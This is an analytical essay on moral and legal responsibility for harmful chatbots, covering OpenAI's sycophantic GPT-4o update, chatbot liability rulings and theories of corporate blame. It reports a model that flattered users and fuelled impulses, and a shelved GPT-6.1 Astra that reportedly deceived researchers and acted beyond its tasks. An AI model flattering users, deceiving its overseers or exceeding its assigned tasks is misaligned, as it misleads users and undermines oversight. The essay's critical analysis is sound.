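The managers who approve releases can stop a model trained on a flawed objective before it can harm users. In April 2025, OpenAI's managers approved a sycophantic update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company and reporters have since described how this happened.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, ChatGPT's memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

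Changes that look harmless one at a time can easily do damage together when a model's reward is a sum of signals. Suppose the primary signal scores a blunt answer 2 points above a flattering one, and each of three new signals scores the flattering answer 0.8 points higher. If engineers add any one of the new signals, the blunt answer still wins by 1.2 points. If they add all three, the flattering answer wins by 0.4.

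The combined model then got generally good results on OpenAI's test sets, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI says they didn't explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about a change in tone and style. The release process included no test for sycophancy, although OpenAI's Model Spec discouraged sycophancy and staff had been discussing the risk in GPT-4o for some time. OpenAI used its tests for hallucination and deception more to track progress than to block launches.

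The managers gave more weight to good numbers than to a few testers' unease, and they released the update. OpenAI finished rolling it out on Friday 25 April. Besides flattering people, the new version validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By Sunday the company could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the system prompt to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

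OpenAI called the launch "the wrong call" and wrote that "it's ultimately our responsibility to interpret that feedback correctly". It clearly accepted that it was answerable, and it rightly didn't blame the users who pressed the thumbs-up button. Whether any particular person was to blame remains unclear, because OpenAI doesn't name the people who made the decision or explain how they weighed the testers' doubts.

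A later New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), drew on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, some of them anonymous. It adds to the company's account in three ways.

OpenAI's engineers had made many versions of the update, and the company tested a handful of them on users. Four employees said users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The share of people who returned each day or week had become an important measure of success at the company.

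The article also suggests that the warning was more specific than OpenAI implied. Three employees said the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. OpenAI's statement that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in hands-on testing could still be true if nobody turned that discussion into a formal finding. Managers may not have read the channel, but its existence makes it harder for them to say that nobody could have told them about the problem.

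Finally, Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that GG, the version OpenAI restored, was sycophantic too. OpenAI had said it gave "more balanced responses", but its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote at the time that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. The company didn't want to go back further because it would have lost GG's gains in mathematics, science and coding. In one respect this choice is harder to excuse than the launch, because by then everyone involved knew about the problem. But the reporters give no measure of how sycophantic GG was, so it is hard to judge whether keeping those gains justified restoring it.

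### What a user test selects for

When a company tries several versions of a model on users and keeps the one they prefer, it is performing a form of selection, even though no weights change. This works like best-of-N with whole models instead of single answers, so more candidates make the selection stronger. If flattery followed a bell curve across versions and users always preferred the most flattering one, the winner of two versions would on average be 0.56 standard deviations more flattering than a typical version, and the winner of five would be 1.16.

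Users also respond to usefulness. But OpenAI had already narrowed the candidates to those that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety, so the remaining versions may have been similar in those respects. The invented figures below show why that similarity matters. In them, users' liking for each version is the sum of its usefulness and its flattery, with equal weight on both.

| Version | Usefulness | Flattery | Users' liking |
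|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.0 | 1 | 9.0 |
| B | 8.3 | 2 | 10.3 |
| C | 8.1 | 4 | 12.1 |

Version C wins because it flatters most, although B is more useful. The earlier tests removed the versions with low usefulness but didn't measure flattery, so the remaining versions differ mostly in how much they flatter. A company can therefore select for flattery even if it doesn't want it and flattery isn't what its users care about most.

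OpenAI's test also wasn't independent of the training. The company had begun to train on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it also used these ratings as one of the measures in its user tests. A model trained to get thumbs-up ratings should do well on a test that counts them, even if its answers haven't improved. Similarly, the shop assistant that Liang and colleagues trained on immediate ratings got good ratings at first but disappointed its customers later.

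How often people return is ambiguous too, because they come back to a chatbot that solves their problems but may also come back to one that tells them they are brilliant. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe research by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology that included a month-long study of 981 people. On average, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes. This doesn't show that heavy use caused these outcomes, since lonely people may simply use chatbots more, but it is a reason not to treat frequent use as proof that a model is good for people.

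None of this proves that HH won the test because of flattery. The versions differed in many ways, so the result by itself shows only that a sycophantic version won, not that sycophancy made it win. OpenAI's teams later concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked. This suggests that users did reward flattery, but the conclusion is about the training, not the test. A company could check whether its test favors praise by giving two groups of users the same model with different system prompts, one of which asks for more praise. If the group that got more praise returned more often, that would show that the test favors praise.

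### Deciding not to release

OpenAI has since shown that it can decide not to release a finished model. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed on 28 September 2026 that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra because of safety concerns. According to a Wall Street Journal report summarised in Gangwar (2026), *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, the company had planned to launch the model in October and expected a major improvement, especially on tasks done without human help. But in internal tests, the report says, the model didn't follow instructions, tried to deceive researchers and acted outside its assigned tasks.

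This decision fits OpenAI's promise after the GPT-4o episode to treat problems such as deception, hallucination and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when user tests looked good. The decision is weaker evidence that the company would hold back a well-loved model that merely flatters users, since a model that deceives its makers and exceeds its instructions is more alarming. Waiting was also easier because OpenAI had released GPT-6 Astra earlier in September and GPT-6 Sol and Luna the week before the announcement.

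Waiting would have been even easier in April 2025. The GPT-4o update was one of a series of improvements to a model people already had, so the managers could have left the existing version in place while staff built a test for sycophancy. The staff wouldn't have had to start from nothing, because Anthropic had developed such a test in 2022.

The answers to the three questions about selection, knowledge and control therefore count against whoever approved the update. They kept a version that users preferred, probably in part because it flattered them. They should have known of the risk, because the company had warned against sycophancy in its own rules and its own testers were uneasy. They could also have delayed the launch, and waiting would have done little harm. In their defence, they ran several kinds of test, most of the results favoured launching, and they reversed the decision within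 days. It is therefore fair to accuse them of carelessness, but not of planning to deceive. Whether OpenAI as a company knew what its tone team knew is a separate question.

### When a business puts the chatbot on its website

A business that runs a chatbot built on someone else's model decides for itself whether to release it. In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. It replied that a traveller could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced fare within 90 days. The answer linked to a page with the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt relied on the chatbot's answer, paid $1,630.36 for two flights and didn't get the reduction.

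In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, Air Canada argued that it couldn't be liable for what its chatbot told people. The adjudicator took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website, that it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay $812.02, including $650.88 in damages.

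The chatbot may not have used a large language model, although people often cite the case as a ruling about AI. The conversation took place before OpenAI launched ChatGPT, and Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how its chatbot worked. The tribunal's reasoning applies either way, because a company is responsible for the information on its website whether a person or a program wrote it. The adjudicator didn't consider whether a software supplier shared the fault, so the decision doesn't show how a business and a developer should divide the cost of an error.

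In May 2025, a court in Georgia ruled for the developer in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case brought by Mark Walters, a radio host. A journalist, Frederick Riehl, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit that involved a gun-rights foundation, and ChatGPT falsely said that the lawsuit accused Walters of embezzling money. Riehl suspected an error, and within 90 minutes he knew that the accusation was invented.

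The law professor Eric Goldman sets out the court's reasons in a blog post, *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* (2025). The court held that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, because he had seen repeated warnings and knew from experience that ChatGPT makes things up. Walters also admitted that he had suffered no actual damages, and he offered no evidence of what a careful publisher in OpenAI's position would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a chatbot that OpenAI knew would make mistakes, but the court replied that such a rule would make developers liable for every error, however much care they took.

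That last point is sound morally as well as legally. A hospital knows its surgeons will sometimes make mistakes, and we don't blame it for opening, only for failing to take reasonable precautions. But the court didn't establish that OpenAI's precautions against false statements were good enough. On negligence, it found only that Walters hadn't shown they were inadequate. On the stricter standard for public figures, it relied on testimony from OpenAI's expert that the company's efforts were "industry-leading". Walters didn't try to rebut that testimony.

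The two decisions are easy to reconcile because Moffatt reasonably believed a false answer and lost money, whereas Riehl didn't believe the one he received and nobody lost anything. Tedone (2026) suggests in *What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* that harder cases will involve people who rely on a false answer or spread it widely. Tedone also asks whether warnings will count as much as chatbots become more accurate and people trust them more.

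### Newer rulings and lawsuits

A German court has since given less weight to warnings. Google's AI Overviews are summaries that a language model writes and Google displays with its search results. When someone searched for a publisher together with the German word for a scam, the overview began with "Yes" and attributed dubious business practices to the company. It had confused the publisher with other firms, and none of the linked pages connected them. On 28 May 2026, the regional court in Munich held that the overview was Google's own statement because only Google could influence the algorithms that produced it (LG München I, 2026). The court ordered Google to stop making most of the disputed claims about the publisher and a company it owns.

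Google argued that users know they shouldn't blindly trust AI and can check the links. The judges answered that a reader's ability to disprove a statement with further research doesn't normally free the person who made it from liability. They added that the overview would be much less useful if readers had to check every link. According to The Decoder's *Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words* (2026), Google said the overwhelming majority of its overviews are accurate and the ruling isn't final.

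German courts don't yet agree. Days later, a Berlin court rejected trademark and unfair-competition claims over AI summaries because it thought users understand them as summaries of other people's pages. The law firm Grünecker, in *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026), finds the Berlin approach more realistic and warns that treating every summary as the search company's own statement could lead to overly restrictive moderation. But when no linked page contains the false claim, as in Munich, it is hard to attribute the claim to anyone but the company.

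In July 2026, a Delaware judge allowed the activist Robby Starbuck to continue a defamation suit against Google over false accusations of sexual assault made by its earlier chatbot, Bard. Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026) reports his unusual allegation that Google deliberately built a bias against him into the model, which he says he learned from the chatbot. The judge made a procedural ruling, declining to dismiss this theory before the parties had exchanged evidence. The chatbot's statement seems very weak evidence of anyone's intentions, since a chatbot that invents crimes can just as easily invent a story about its own training.

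Several US states have challenged sycophancy more directly. On 14 October 2026, the attorneys general of eight states filed separate suits against OpenAI, following one by Florida in June. According to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026), the states mainly allege that the company made unfounded safety claims about harmful products. They also allege that it falsely presented ChatGPT as "trustworthy and reliable", and they cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI was trying to manipulate users and make them dependent. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* reports a further suit against both the company and Altman personally.

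These are allegations, and OpenAI disputes how they portray it. *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) quotes a statement in which the company said that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", that no system can be perfect, and that it wanted to work with states on industry-wide policies.

Even if the states win, a court might decide only that OpenAI's public claims misled consumers, and a company can make misleading claims however carefully it trains its models. The Munich order settles even less about blame, because German law allows a court to forbid a false statement without finding anyone at fault. The finding against Air Canada comes closest to moral criticism, since the adjudicator said the company hadn't taken reasonable care. But he didn't ask who at the airline should have checked the chatbot, or what that person knew.

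### What a business can check

A business that builds on a model usually has less control over it than the developer but knows more about its own subject. An airline wrote its own refund policy, which OpenAI can't be expected to know. If a chatbot gets 3% of customers' questions about fares wrong, an employee who tries 100 typical questions has about a 95% chance of finding at least one error, since $1 - 0.97^{100} \approx 0.95$. This test takes a day or two at most. So a business has a poor excuse for false answers about its own products, but a much better one for false answers about unrelated subjects, such as Kalai's dissertation.

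A business can also select for confident errors itself. If it tries three models and keeps the one with the highest customer satisfaction, it runs the same kind of user test as OpenAI, with the same weakness. A business whose system prompt tells the assistant never to admit uncertainty can't pass the blame to the developer, though the developer may share it if training made the model too willing to comply.

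The business has a stronger defence if the model changes after the business has finished testing it. OpenAI concedes that it didn't proactively announce its April 2025 update to ChatGPT and that its release notes didn't include enough information about it. If a developer gave as little notice of a change to a model that other firms rely on, a firm that had carefully tested the old version wouldn't know to test again. The developer would then be the better candidate for blame.

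### Users wanted it

Companies accused of releasing a flattering model can say, with some truth, that they gave people what they wanted. Users in the test preferred HH, and when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with the less flattering GPT-5 in August 2025, some people complained that it felt colder and that they had lost a friend. A company does nothing wrong by giving encouragement to someone who asks for it and knows that she is getting it.

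But most people who like being told that their business plan is brilliant like it because they think it might be true, and the flattery produced that belief. A fair test of this defence is whether users would still want the answer if they knew how the model had arrived at it. Many apparently wouldn't, since people began complaining about HH's unearned praise almost as soon as OpenAI released it.

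Average satisfaction scores can also hide serious harm to a few people, so they can't justify a release by themselves. After the release of GPT-5, OpenAI estimated that 0.07% of users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. The estimate doesn't show that ChatGPT caused these symptoms. But if the same share applied to a test with 10,000 users, about seven would be in this group, and even a disastrous effect on all seven would barely change the average. They might also rate the model highly, because a chatbot that agrees with a delusion can be pleasant to talk to. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, including three who died.

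### The warning was there

ChatGPT's website carried a small notice that it "can make mistakes". Such warnings are better than nothing, and they helped OpenAI in court because Riehl understood and acted on them. But he was a journalist who knew how the chatbot behaved and had other reasons for suspicion. Most users know less, and they can't tell from the notice which answers to doubt.

The same notice appears with every answer, right or wrong. An analysis by the start-up Oumi, described in The Decoder, found that Google's AI Overviews were correct 91% of the time. At that rate, a reader has to check about 11 overviews to find one error. Readers often couldn't confirm an answer by following its links, because the linked pages didn't support 56% of the correct answers. A company that relies on a general warning therefore leaves users with a lot of checking, which it could reduce by training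 the model to express doubt where it is likely to be wrong.

A warning is a particularly weak excuse for a company that has also rewarded the model for sounding sure, because the confident tone undermines the warning. A warning also doesn't protect the people an answer is about, such as Walters. He never agreed to the risk, and if Riehl had ignored the warning he saw and published the story, the warning would not have helped Walters.

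### Competitors do the same

In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told employees that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen". According to employees who saw his message, he wrote that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and he linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. A company in this position can argue that making its chatbot less flattering would drive users to a more flattering rival and leave nobody better off.

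This could sometimes be true. Suppose two companies have 50 million users each, and either would take 5 million from the other if only its own model flattered users. Each then has a reason to flatter, whether or not its rival does. If both do, each still has 50 million users, but all 100 million get worse answers. This pressure makes it harder for a company to act well, which bears on whether it had a reasonable alternative.

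But competition excuses much less than companies might hope. A company doesn't lose users by testing for sycophancy, so competition can't explain why OpenAI had no such test in its release process. Anthropic already had one, so it also wasn't true that every company lacked one. And the company that withheld GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 was competing hard at the time.

The legal version of this defence compares a company with its industry, as the court did in *Walters*. Goldman objects that OpenAI is large enough to essentially set the standard by which courts will judge it. The comparison is also uninformative if no company in the industry takes enough care. If every developer released models without testing them for sycophancy, all of them would meet the industry's standard, but that would not make their users any safer.

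If competition does prevent companies from acting well alone, they should support rules that bind all of them, such as a required sycophancy test before release. OpenAI says it wants policies for the entire industry, which is consistent with this defence, but it can already afford such a test and doesn't need to wait for a law to run one.

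## Whether a company as a whole can be responsible

After the GPT-4o update, OpenAI wrote that interpreting users' feedback correctly was "ultimately our responsibility". "Our" could mean the managers who approved the launch, everyone at OpenAI, or the company itself, as distinct from the people in it. Courts often order companies to pay damages, but philosophers disagree about whether a company can deserve moral blame or whether blaming it is only shorthand for blaming people who work there.

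*Group Responsibility* (List, 2019) uses the sinking of the Herald of Free Enterprise to illustrate the problem. The ferry sank on its way from Zeebrugge to Dover in 1987, killing almost two hundred people. An inquiry found that the company running it was extremely careless about safety, yet no individual bore legal responsibility that seemed proportionate to the harm. Philosophers call this a responsibility gap, where someone seemingly ought to answer for a harm but nobody meets the conditions for doing so.

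Blaming the company would close the responsibility gap, but List warns that wanting someone to blame doesn't show that anyone is to blame. If an unforeseeable stampede injures pedestrians, perhaps no individual did anything wrong, and the crowd can't have done wrong because it isn't an agent. If a ferry company can be to blame when a crowd can't, it must be because of how the company is organised.

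### Decision structures

The philosopher Peter French argued in 1979 that a company can act intentionally because it has what he called a corporate internal decision structure. One part of the structure is a chart of who holds which position and who answers to whom. The other is a set of rules, based on the company's procedures and basic policies, for recognising a decision as the company's. The lecture notes *Corporate Moral Agency* compare these to chess, where the chart corresponds to the pieces and the rules to the moves each piece can make. Pushing a piece of wood across a board counts as a chess move only because of the rules.

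One event can be described both as "the manager signed a form" and as "the company launched a model". French thinks the second description is true when the manager follows the company's procedures and carries out its policy. The company has launched a flattering chatbot if its usual committee approves it, but not if an engineer secretly puts it online.

Strudler (2023), in *The Contours of Corporate Moral Agency*, objects that anyone can draw an organisation chart. He imagines drawing one that lists himself, the reader and Boris Johnson as members of an organisation whose policies allow him to commit crimes, and then painting graffiti on Pasadena City Hall. The other two have done nothing, and it would be odd to say that the organisation painted the graffiti. A real company differs because its staff follow the structure, but French still has to explain why following it creates something that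 can deserve blame.

### Conditions for blaming a group

In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set out three conditions for holding any agent responsible and ask whether groups can meet them. The agent must face a significant choice, one in which it could do right or wrong. It must have the understanding and access to evidence needed to judge the options. It must also have the control needed to choose between them.

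List counts something as an agent if it represents how things are, has goals, and acts on both, and he accepts that even a thermostat can qualify. A moral agent must also be able to judge whether a choice is right and act on that judgement. A company could do this through a committee with the power to reject a chatbot for misleading people. A company whose software automatically launched whichever version users liked best would be more like the thermostat, at least in how it launches chatbots.

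Control is the hardest condition to establish. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* (2005) objects that List and Pettit argue only that control is no more puzzling for groups than for individuals, without explaining how a group could have it. But List and Pettit do distinguish a "programming" cause from an "implementing" cause. Suppose a company's policy is to launch any version that wins its user test. Maria normally signs the approval, but Tom signs when she is away. The policy is the programming cause because it makes it nearly certain that somebody will sign, and whoever signs is the implementing cause. Replacing Maria wouldn't prevent the launch, but changing the policy would. That gives a reasonable sense in which the company controls what it launches, although people wrote the policy and could refuse to follow it.

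### A launch that most reviewers oppose

List and Pettit argue that a company's judgement is more than a summary of what its members think. Their main argument is a voting puzzle that legal scholars first noticed in courts. The following example of it is invented.

Three reviewers decide whether to launch a chatbot. They agree that the company should launch it only if it has passed its tests and would serve users well.

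| | Tests passed? | Users served? | Launch? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Reviewer 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Reviewer 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

If the company asks the reviewers directly whether to launch, it doesn't launch. If it has them vote on each premise and draws the conclusion from the results, it launches a chatbot that two of its three reviewers think it should hold back. List calls this second method the premise-based procedure. Its advantage is that the company can give consistent reasons for what it does. A company that voted separately on the premises and the conclusion would have to announce that the tests were passed and users would be served, but that it wasn't launching, even though under its own rule it should.

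The puzzle can arise with an ordinary set of reviewers. Suppose each reviewer says yes to each question 70% of the time, independently of the other answers. Majorities then accept both premises about 61.5% of the time, but a majority favours launching only about 48.5% of the time, so the two methods disagree in about 13% of cases. Real reviewers discuss the evidence and influence one another, so the true figure could be quite different.

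The disagreement can also be more extreme. List describes a court that can find someone liable for breaking a contract only if the answer to three questions is yes. Each of the three judges says no to a different question, so each question gets a majority of yes votes, although no judge thinks the defendant is liable. No voting method avoids this problem altogether. A group that wants consistent views on connected questions can't always follow the majority on every one.

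This is good evidence that "the company judged that it should launch" doesn't mean the same as "most reviewers judged that it should launch". It is weaker evidence that nobody in the company is to blame, because Reviewers 2 and 3 can see the result before launch and could object, and somebody chose the procedure. Nobody would blame a spreadsheet that applied the same rule, even though it would also produce a conclusion that most reviewers reject.

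Pettit's argument in *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation* could explain why a company can be responsible when a spreadsheet cannot. He argues that corporations are conversable agents, which roughly means that others can reason with them and hold them to their word, and that conversable agents are fit to be held responsible. On his account, a corporation's members treat what their spokespeople say as something "they have to live up to". For example, OpenAI promised in 2025 to let deception and hallucination block a launch. Users can hold the company to that promise even after everyone who drafted it has left, and it is hard to describe this as holding any particular employee to her word.

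### Group lies and group bullshit

Holding a company to its word also raises the question of whether it was sincere. Jennifer Lackey, a philosopher at Northwestern University, addresses this question in *The Epistemology of Groups* (2021). A review of the book under the same title (Graf, 2021) describes two of her examples. In one, the tobacco company Philip Morris lied about the dangers of smoking. In the other, BP's executive committee spread misinformation about the chemicals used to clean up the 2010 Deepwater Horizon oil spill. Lackey counts the BP case as group bullshit, in Frankfurt's sense of speaking without caring what is true.

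On her view, a group lies when it states something it believes is false, intending to deceive. *When Do Groups Know*, in The Philosophers' Magazine, points out that BP could have lied about the safety of the chemicals only if it believed they were unsafe. If BP had no belief either way, its statement might still be bullshit. So we need to know what a company believes to distinguish its lies from its bullshit and its honest mistakes.

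Lackey argues that a group believes something if a significant percentage of its operative members believe it and combining their reasons doesn't produce a seriously incoherent set of beliefs. The operative members are those who determine what the group believes, such as a board of directors.

She rejects the view that a company believes whatever follows from premises that most of its operative members accept. She also rejects the view that it believes whatever its members jointly agree to accept, because executives could then turn the lie that smoking is safe into a sincere statement just by agreeing to accept it. Schwengerer (2022), in *Defending Joint Acceptance Accounts of Group Belief*, replies that her argument from group lies isn't decisive. But she seems right that a company shouldn't be able to make a statement sincere simply by voting for it.

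The two accounts lead to different conclusions about the invented launch. As paraphrased in *Believing is said of groups in many ways* (2021), the premise-based account also requires the members to know that the conclusion is true exactly when the premises are. The reviewers do know this, so on that account the company believes that it should launch. On Lackey's account it apparently believes the opposite, because two of the three reviewers do, and their reasons (failed tests and badly served users) could both be correct. If the company then said "We believe this chatbot is ready", the statement would be sincere on the premise-based account, but on Lackey's it would be false, and a lie if the company intended to deceive.

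### When everyone cares and nobody checks

A company can also be indifferent to truth even when all its employees care about it. Suppose a company announces that its new chatbot gives reliable answers about real people. The training team and the reviewers both believe this, but each leaves the facts to the other to check, so neither does. Everyone is sincere and would be upset to learn that the chatbot makes up dissertation titles. But the company would have published the same announcement even if the chatbot made up half of them, because the process behind the announcement doesn't depend on whether it is true.

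All the employees believe the announcement, but their reasons contradict one another because each team thinks the other does the checking. Their combined reasons are incoherent, so under Lackey's second condition the company arguably doesn't believe its own announcement. It has made a claim it doesn't believe, as in group bullshit, even though no employee has done so. This case goes further than Lackey's example of BP, in which the executives spread the misinformation together.

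Still, a missing check may be only an oversight, and someone who forgets to check a fact isn't necessarily a bullshitter. To show that the company's indifference is blameworthy, an investigator would need evidence of how it operates over time. Job descriptions and meeting records could show whether checking was anyone's task and whether anyone had proposed it. Test plans could show whether any result would have changed the announcement, since a test that can't delay or change anything is poor evidence of care. The best evidence would be what the company did after a user or an employee reported invented titles. If it put someone in charge of checking, the missing check was probably an oversight. If reports kept arriving and successive managers read them but nobody was assigned to check, the company itself would look indifferent.

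The investigator would also have to rule out the simpler explanation that one manager cancelled the checks to save money and hid this from everyone else. In that case, the indifference would be hers rather than the company's. The company might still be at fault for letting one person cancel the checks unnoticed.

Lackey's account of justified belief helps determine what a company should have known. Roughly, a group's belief is justified only if its operative members have good reasons for it and would still have them after sharing all their evidence and discussing it properly. In the example, a five-minute meeting between the two teams would have revealed that nobody had checked anything.

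The same idea applies to whether OpenAI knew what its tone team knew about sycophancy before the GPT-4o launch. Lackey denies that a group knows something just because the information exists somewhere within it. If the people who decided on the launch were the operative members and hadn't heard about the team's discussion, then on her view the company didn't know. Graf thinks she goes too far in ruling out all such distributed knowledge, and notes that similar ideas have an important place in US law. The disagreement may not matter much for blame, because even if a company didn't know, it should have known if it had the information but no reliable way to get it to the people deciding.

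### Whether only people can be to blame

Many philosophers reject all this because they think only individuals can be guilty. H. D. Lewis wrote in 1948 that collective responsibility is "barbarous", since a person is guilty only for conduct that he himself considered wrong. This is a good objection to blaming a cook in OpenAI's canteen for a sycophantic chatbot. It is less effective against blaming OpenAI itself, because blame for an organised group doesn't automatically pass to its members. Virginia Held, whom List quotes, made this point in 1970, arguing that a description of an organised group has to include how it makes decisions as well as who its members are.

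Others object that companies have no minds. R. S. Downie argued that collectives don't make moral choices and so can't have moral faults, and Matthew Baddorf argues that they can't be responsible because they aren't conscious. List agrees that companies aren't conscious. But he thinks consciousness matters for whether something has rights of its own, and that responsibility requires only the ability to make moral judgements and act on them. A company can't feel hurt by blame, but the prospect of a regulator fining it or restricting what it does can change its decisions.

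List's reply may seem to make chatbots responsible too, if they can produce moral judgements and act on them. He allows that sophisticated future robots might qualify. But someone who agrees with Keshet that a language model's words mean nothing to the model can still treat companies differently. When a committee debates whether a launch would mislead users, its members understand what they are saying. This defence concedes something to the individualists, because the company's understanding then comes from its members. But the voting puzzle shows that the company's decisions need not be its members' own.

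### Whether it is really the managers

Strudler grants that groups can be agents but denies that a large company is one. At Volkswagen, engineers directed by managers built devices that made diesel cars look cleaner in emissions tests than they were on the road. Most employees fitted windscreens, cleaned floors or served food and knew nothing about the devices. Strudler compares these employees with the enslaved crew of a ship that three pirates have seized. If the pirates turn the ship south while the crew scrubs the deck, the turn is the act of the pirates, not of everyone on board as a group.

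Strudler isn't convinced by Pettit's idea that employees commit themselves to what their leaders say. He thinks most people commit themselves only to doing their jobs. He also argues that if "Volkswagen" just means its management, blaming Volkswagen as well as its managers adds nothing.

This is a strong argument when a few people plan a fraud and hide it. It is weaker when nobody checks a chatbot's facts, because no small group planned that. The managers who let the check lapse may have left, and their successors may reasonably have assumed that it still existed. List would add that a company's action needn't be the action of each of its parts, just as a person's action isn't the action of her visual cortex. Strudler could answer that a missing check is then just a bad arrangement, which, like a storm, can cause harm but can't be guilty. His answer is hard to refute if the company has no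 way to notice and correct the gap, but much less convincing if the company has one and ignores what it learns.

Even if Strudler is right about blame, the company can still have a duty to correct the false announcement and compensate people who relied on it. The present managers may have to arrange this, but the duty would be the company's rather than theirs.

A more practical worry is that blaming the company protects the people who run it. Garrett (1989) describes the political appeal of the claim that a corporation's responsibility sometimes can't be redistributed to individuals, even in principle. The claim would give liberals a target for their outrage and let conservatives insist that the managers were innocent. Managers at a chatbot company would have reason to welcome it, because it could clear them of blame.

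List's view doesn't give her that protection. He holds that people can still be responsible for carrying out a group's decisions, for authorising them, and for designing the organisation, provided they acted knowingly and voluntarily. The manager who signs off on a launch, the directors who approve the testing budget and the founder who set up the launch committee could all be to blame alongside the company. Blaming one party doesn't have to reduce the blame on another. Texas, for example, is suing both OpenAI and its chief executive.

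The protection is more likely to come from careless practice, as when a company pays a fine and nobody asks who ignored the warnings. List suggests that the law could require powerful organisations in high-stakes fields to show that they are fit to be held responsible before they are licensed to operate. For a chatbot company, this might mean naming someone to check factual claims, with the power to delay a launch, which would make it much harder for everyone to say that checking was somebody else's task.

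### Chains of separate firms

A chatbot's answers usually depend on several firms. One might recruit raters, another might train the model, and an airline might put the chatbot on its website. French distinguishes an aggregate, which is a collection of people, from a conglomerate, whose organisation gives it an identity beyond that of its members. Together, these firms are closer to an aggregate, because they have contracts with one another but no common committee, no shared policy on what to launch, and no spokesperson whose promises bind them all. The voting puzzle can't arise because they never combine their judgements into one decision.

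A firm's boundaries don't always match its payroll. Strudler describes Gustav, who trims trees as a Volkswagen employee until the company fires him and hires his new business to do the same work. It would be arbitrary to say that Volkswagen trimmed the trees before the change but not after it. Strudler uses the case to argue against French, but it also helps with outsourced rating. If a developer instructs an agency's raters to put helpfulness above truthfulness, that is the developer's policy, whoever pays the raters. But if the agency cuts the time for each comparison without telling the developer, that decision is the agency's.

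Several firms could become one agent for some purposes by setting up a joint board with the power to stop a release. Without something like that, each firm can be responsible for its own part, including what it assumed about the others. Suppose the developer expects the airline to check answers about fares, and the airline expects the developer to have checked them already. This is the same mistake the training team and the reviewers made, but the two firms don't belong to a larger company whose job was to notice it.

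## Responsibility spread across many parties

When the airline's chatbot gives a false answer about fares, the airline and the developer can each blame the other, and people inside each firm can blame their colleagues. Political theorist Dennis Thompson (1980) named this the problem of many hands in *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials*. He observed that so many officials contribute to government decisions, in such different ways, that it is hard to hold any of them morally responsible.

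When many people contribute to a bad outcome, the usual response is to blame whoever is at the top or the whole group. Thompson thinks both responses distort what responsibility means. He would instead ask whether each person helped cause the outcome and whether ignorance or compulsion excuses them.

In *Designing Responsibility* (2017), Thompson recommends describing the outcome narrowly. It may be impossible to name anyone who caused the environmental damage from an oil spill, but investigators can often find out who skipped the usual precautions while drilling. Similarly, it is hard to say who is responsible for chatbots misleading people, but easier to identify the few people who could have asked for a sycophancy test before OpenAI released the GPT-4o update without one.

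Thompson also rejects the excuse that someone else would have done it anyway. If a manager who approved a release could use this excuse, so could any manager who might have replaced her, and nobody would be responsible for the release.

### Four barriers in computing

In 1996, the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum warned that computers were eroding accountability, because fewer people were stepping forward to answer for harm. She described four barriers to accountability: "many hands", "bugs", blaming the computer, and ownership without liability. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022), which Nissenbaum co-wrote, applies these barriers to machine learning.

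The problem of many hands gets worse when developers reuse trained models, because many people contributed to each of those models too. An engineer who downloads a public reward model also relies on the raters whose choices trained it and the people who wrote the raters' instructions, and she may not be able to name any of them. Cooper and colleagues still think that tracing the resulting harms is a solvable technical problem.

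Programmers have long excused "bugs" as a natural hazard of software. Machine learning makes the excuse more plausible, because some error is normal in any statistical system. Cooper and colleagues imagine a program that detects skin cancer with 94% accuracy. Its makers could excuse every missed tumour as part of the expected 6%, even though someone decided that 6% was acceptable. A developer could misuse OpenAI's proof about pretraining errors in the same way, although OpenAI says that hallucinations aren't inevitable.

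Which errors count as unavoidable also changes as tools improve. Kalai and colleagues' check for inconsistent answers prevents many wrong answers but also some right ones, so a developer may have a reason not to use it. But a developer who decides against it has chosen to accept the extra errors, and can no longer call them a hazard of the technology.

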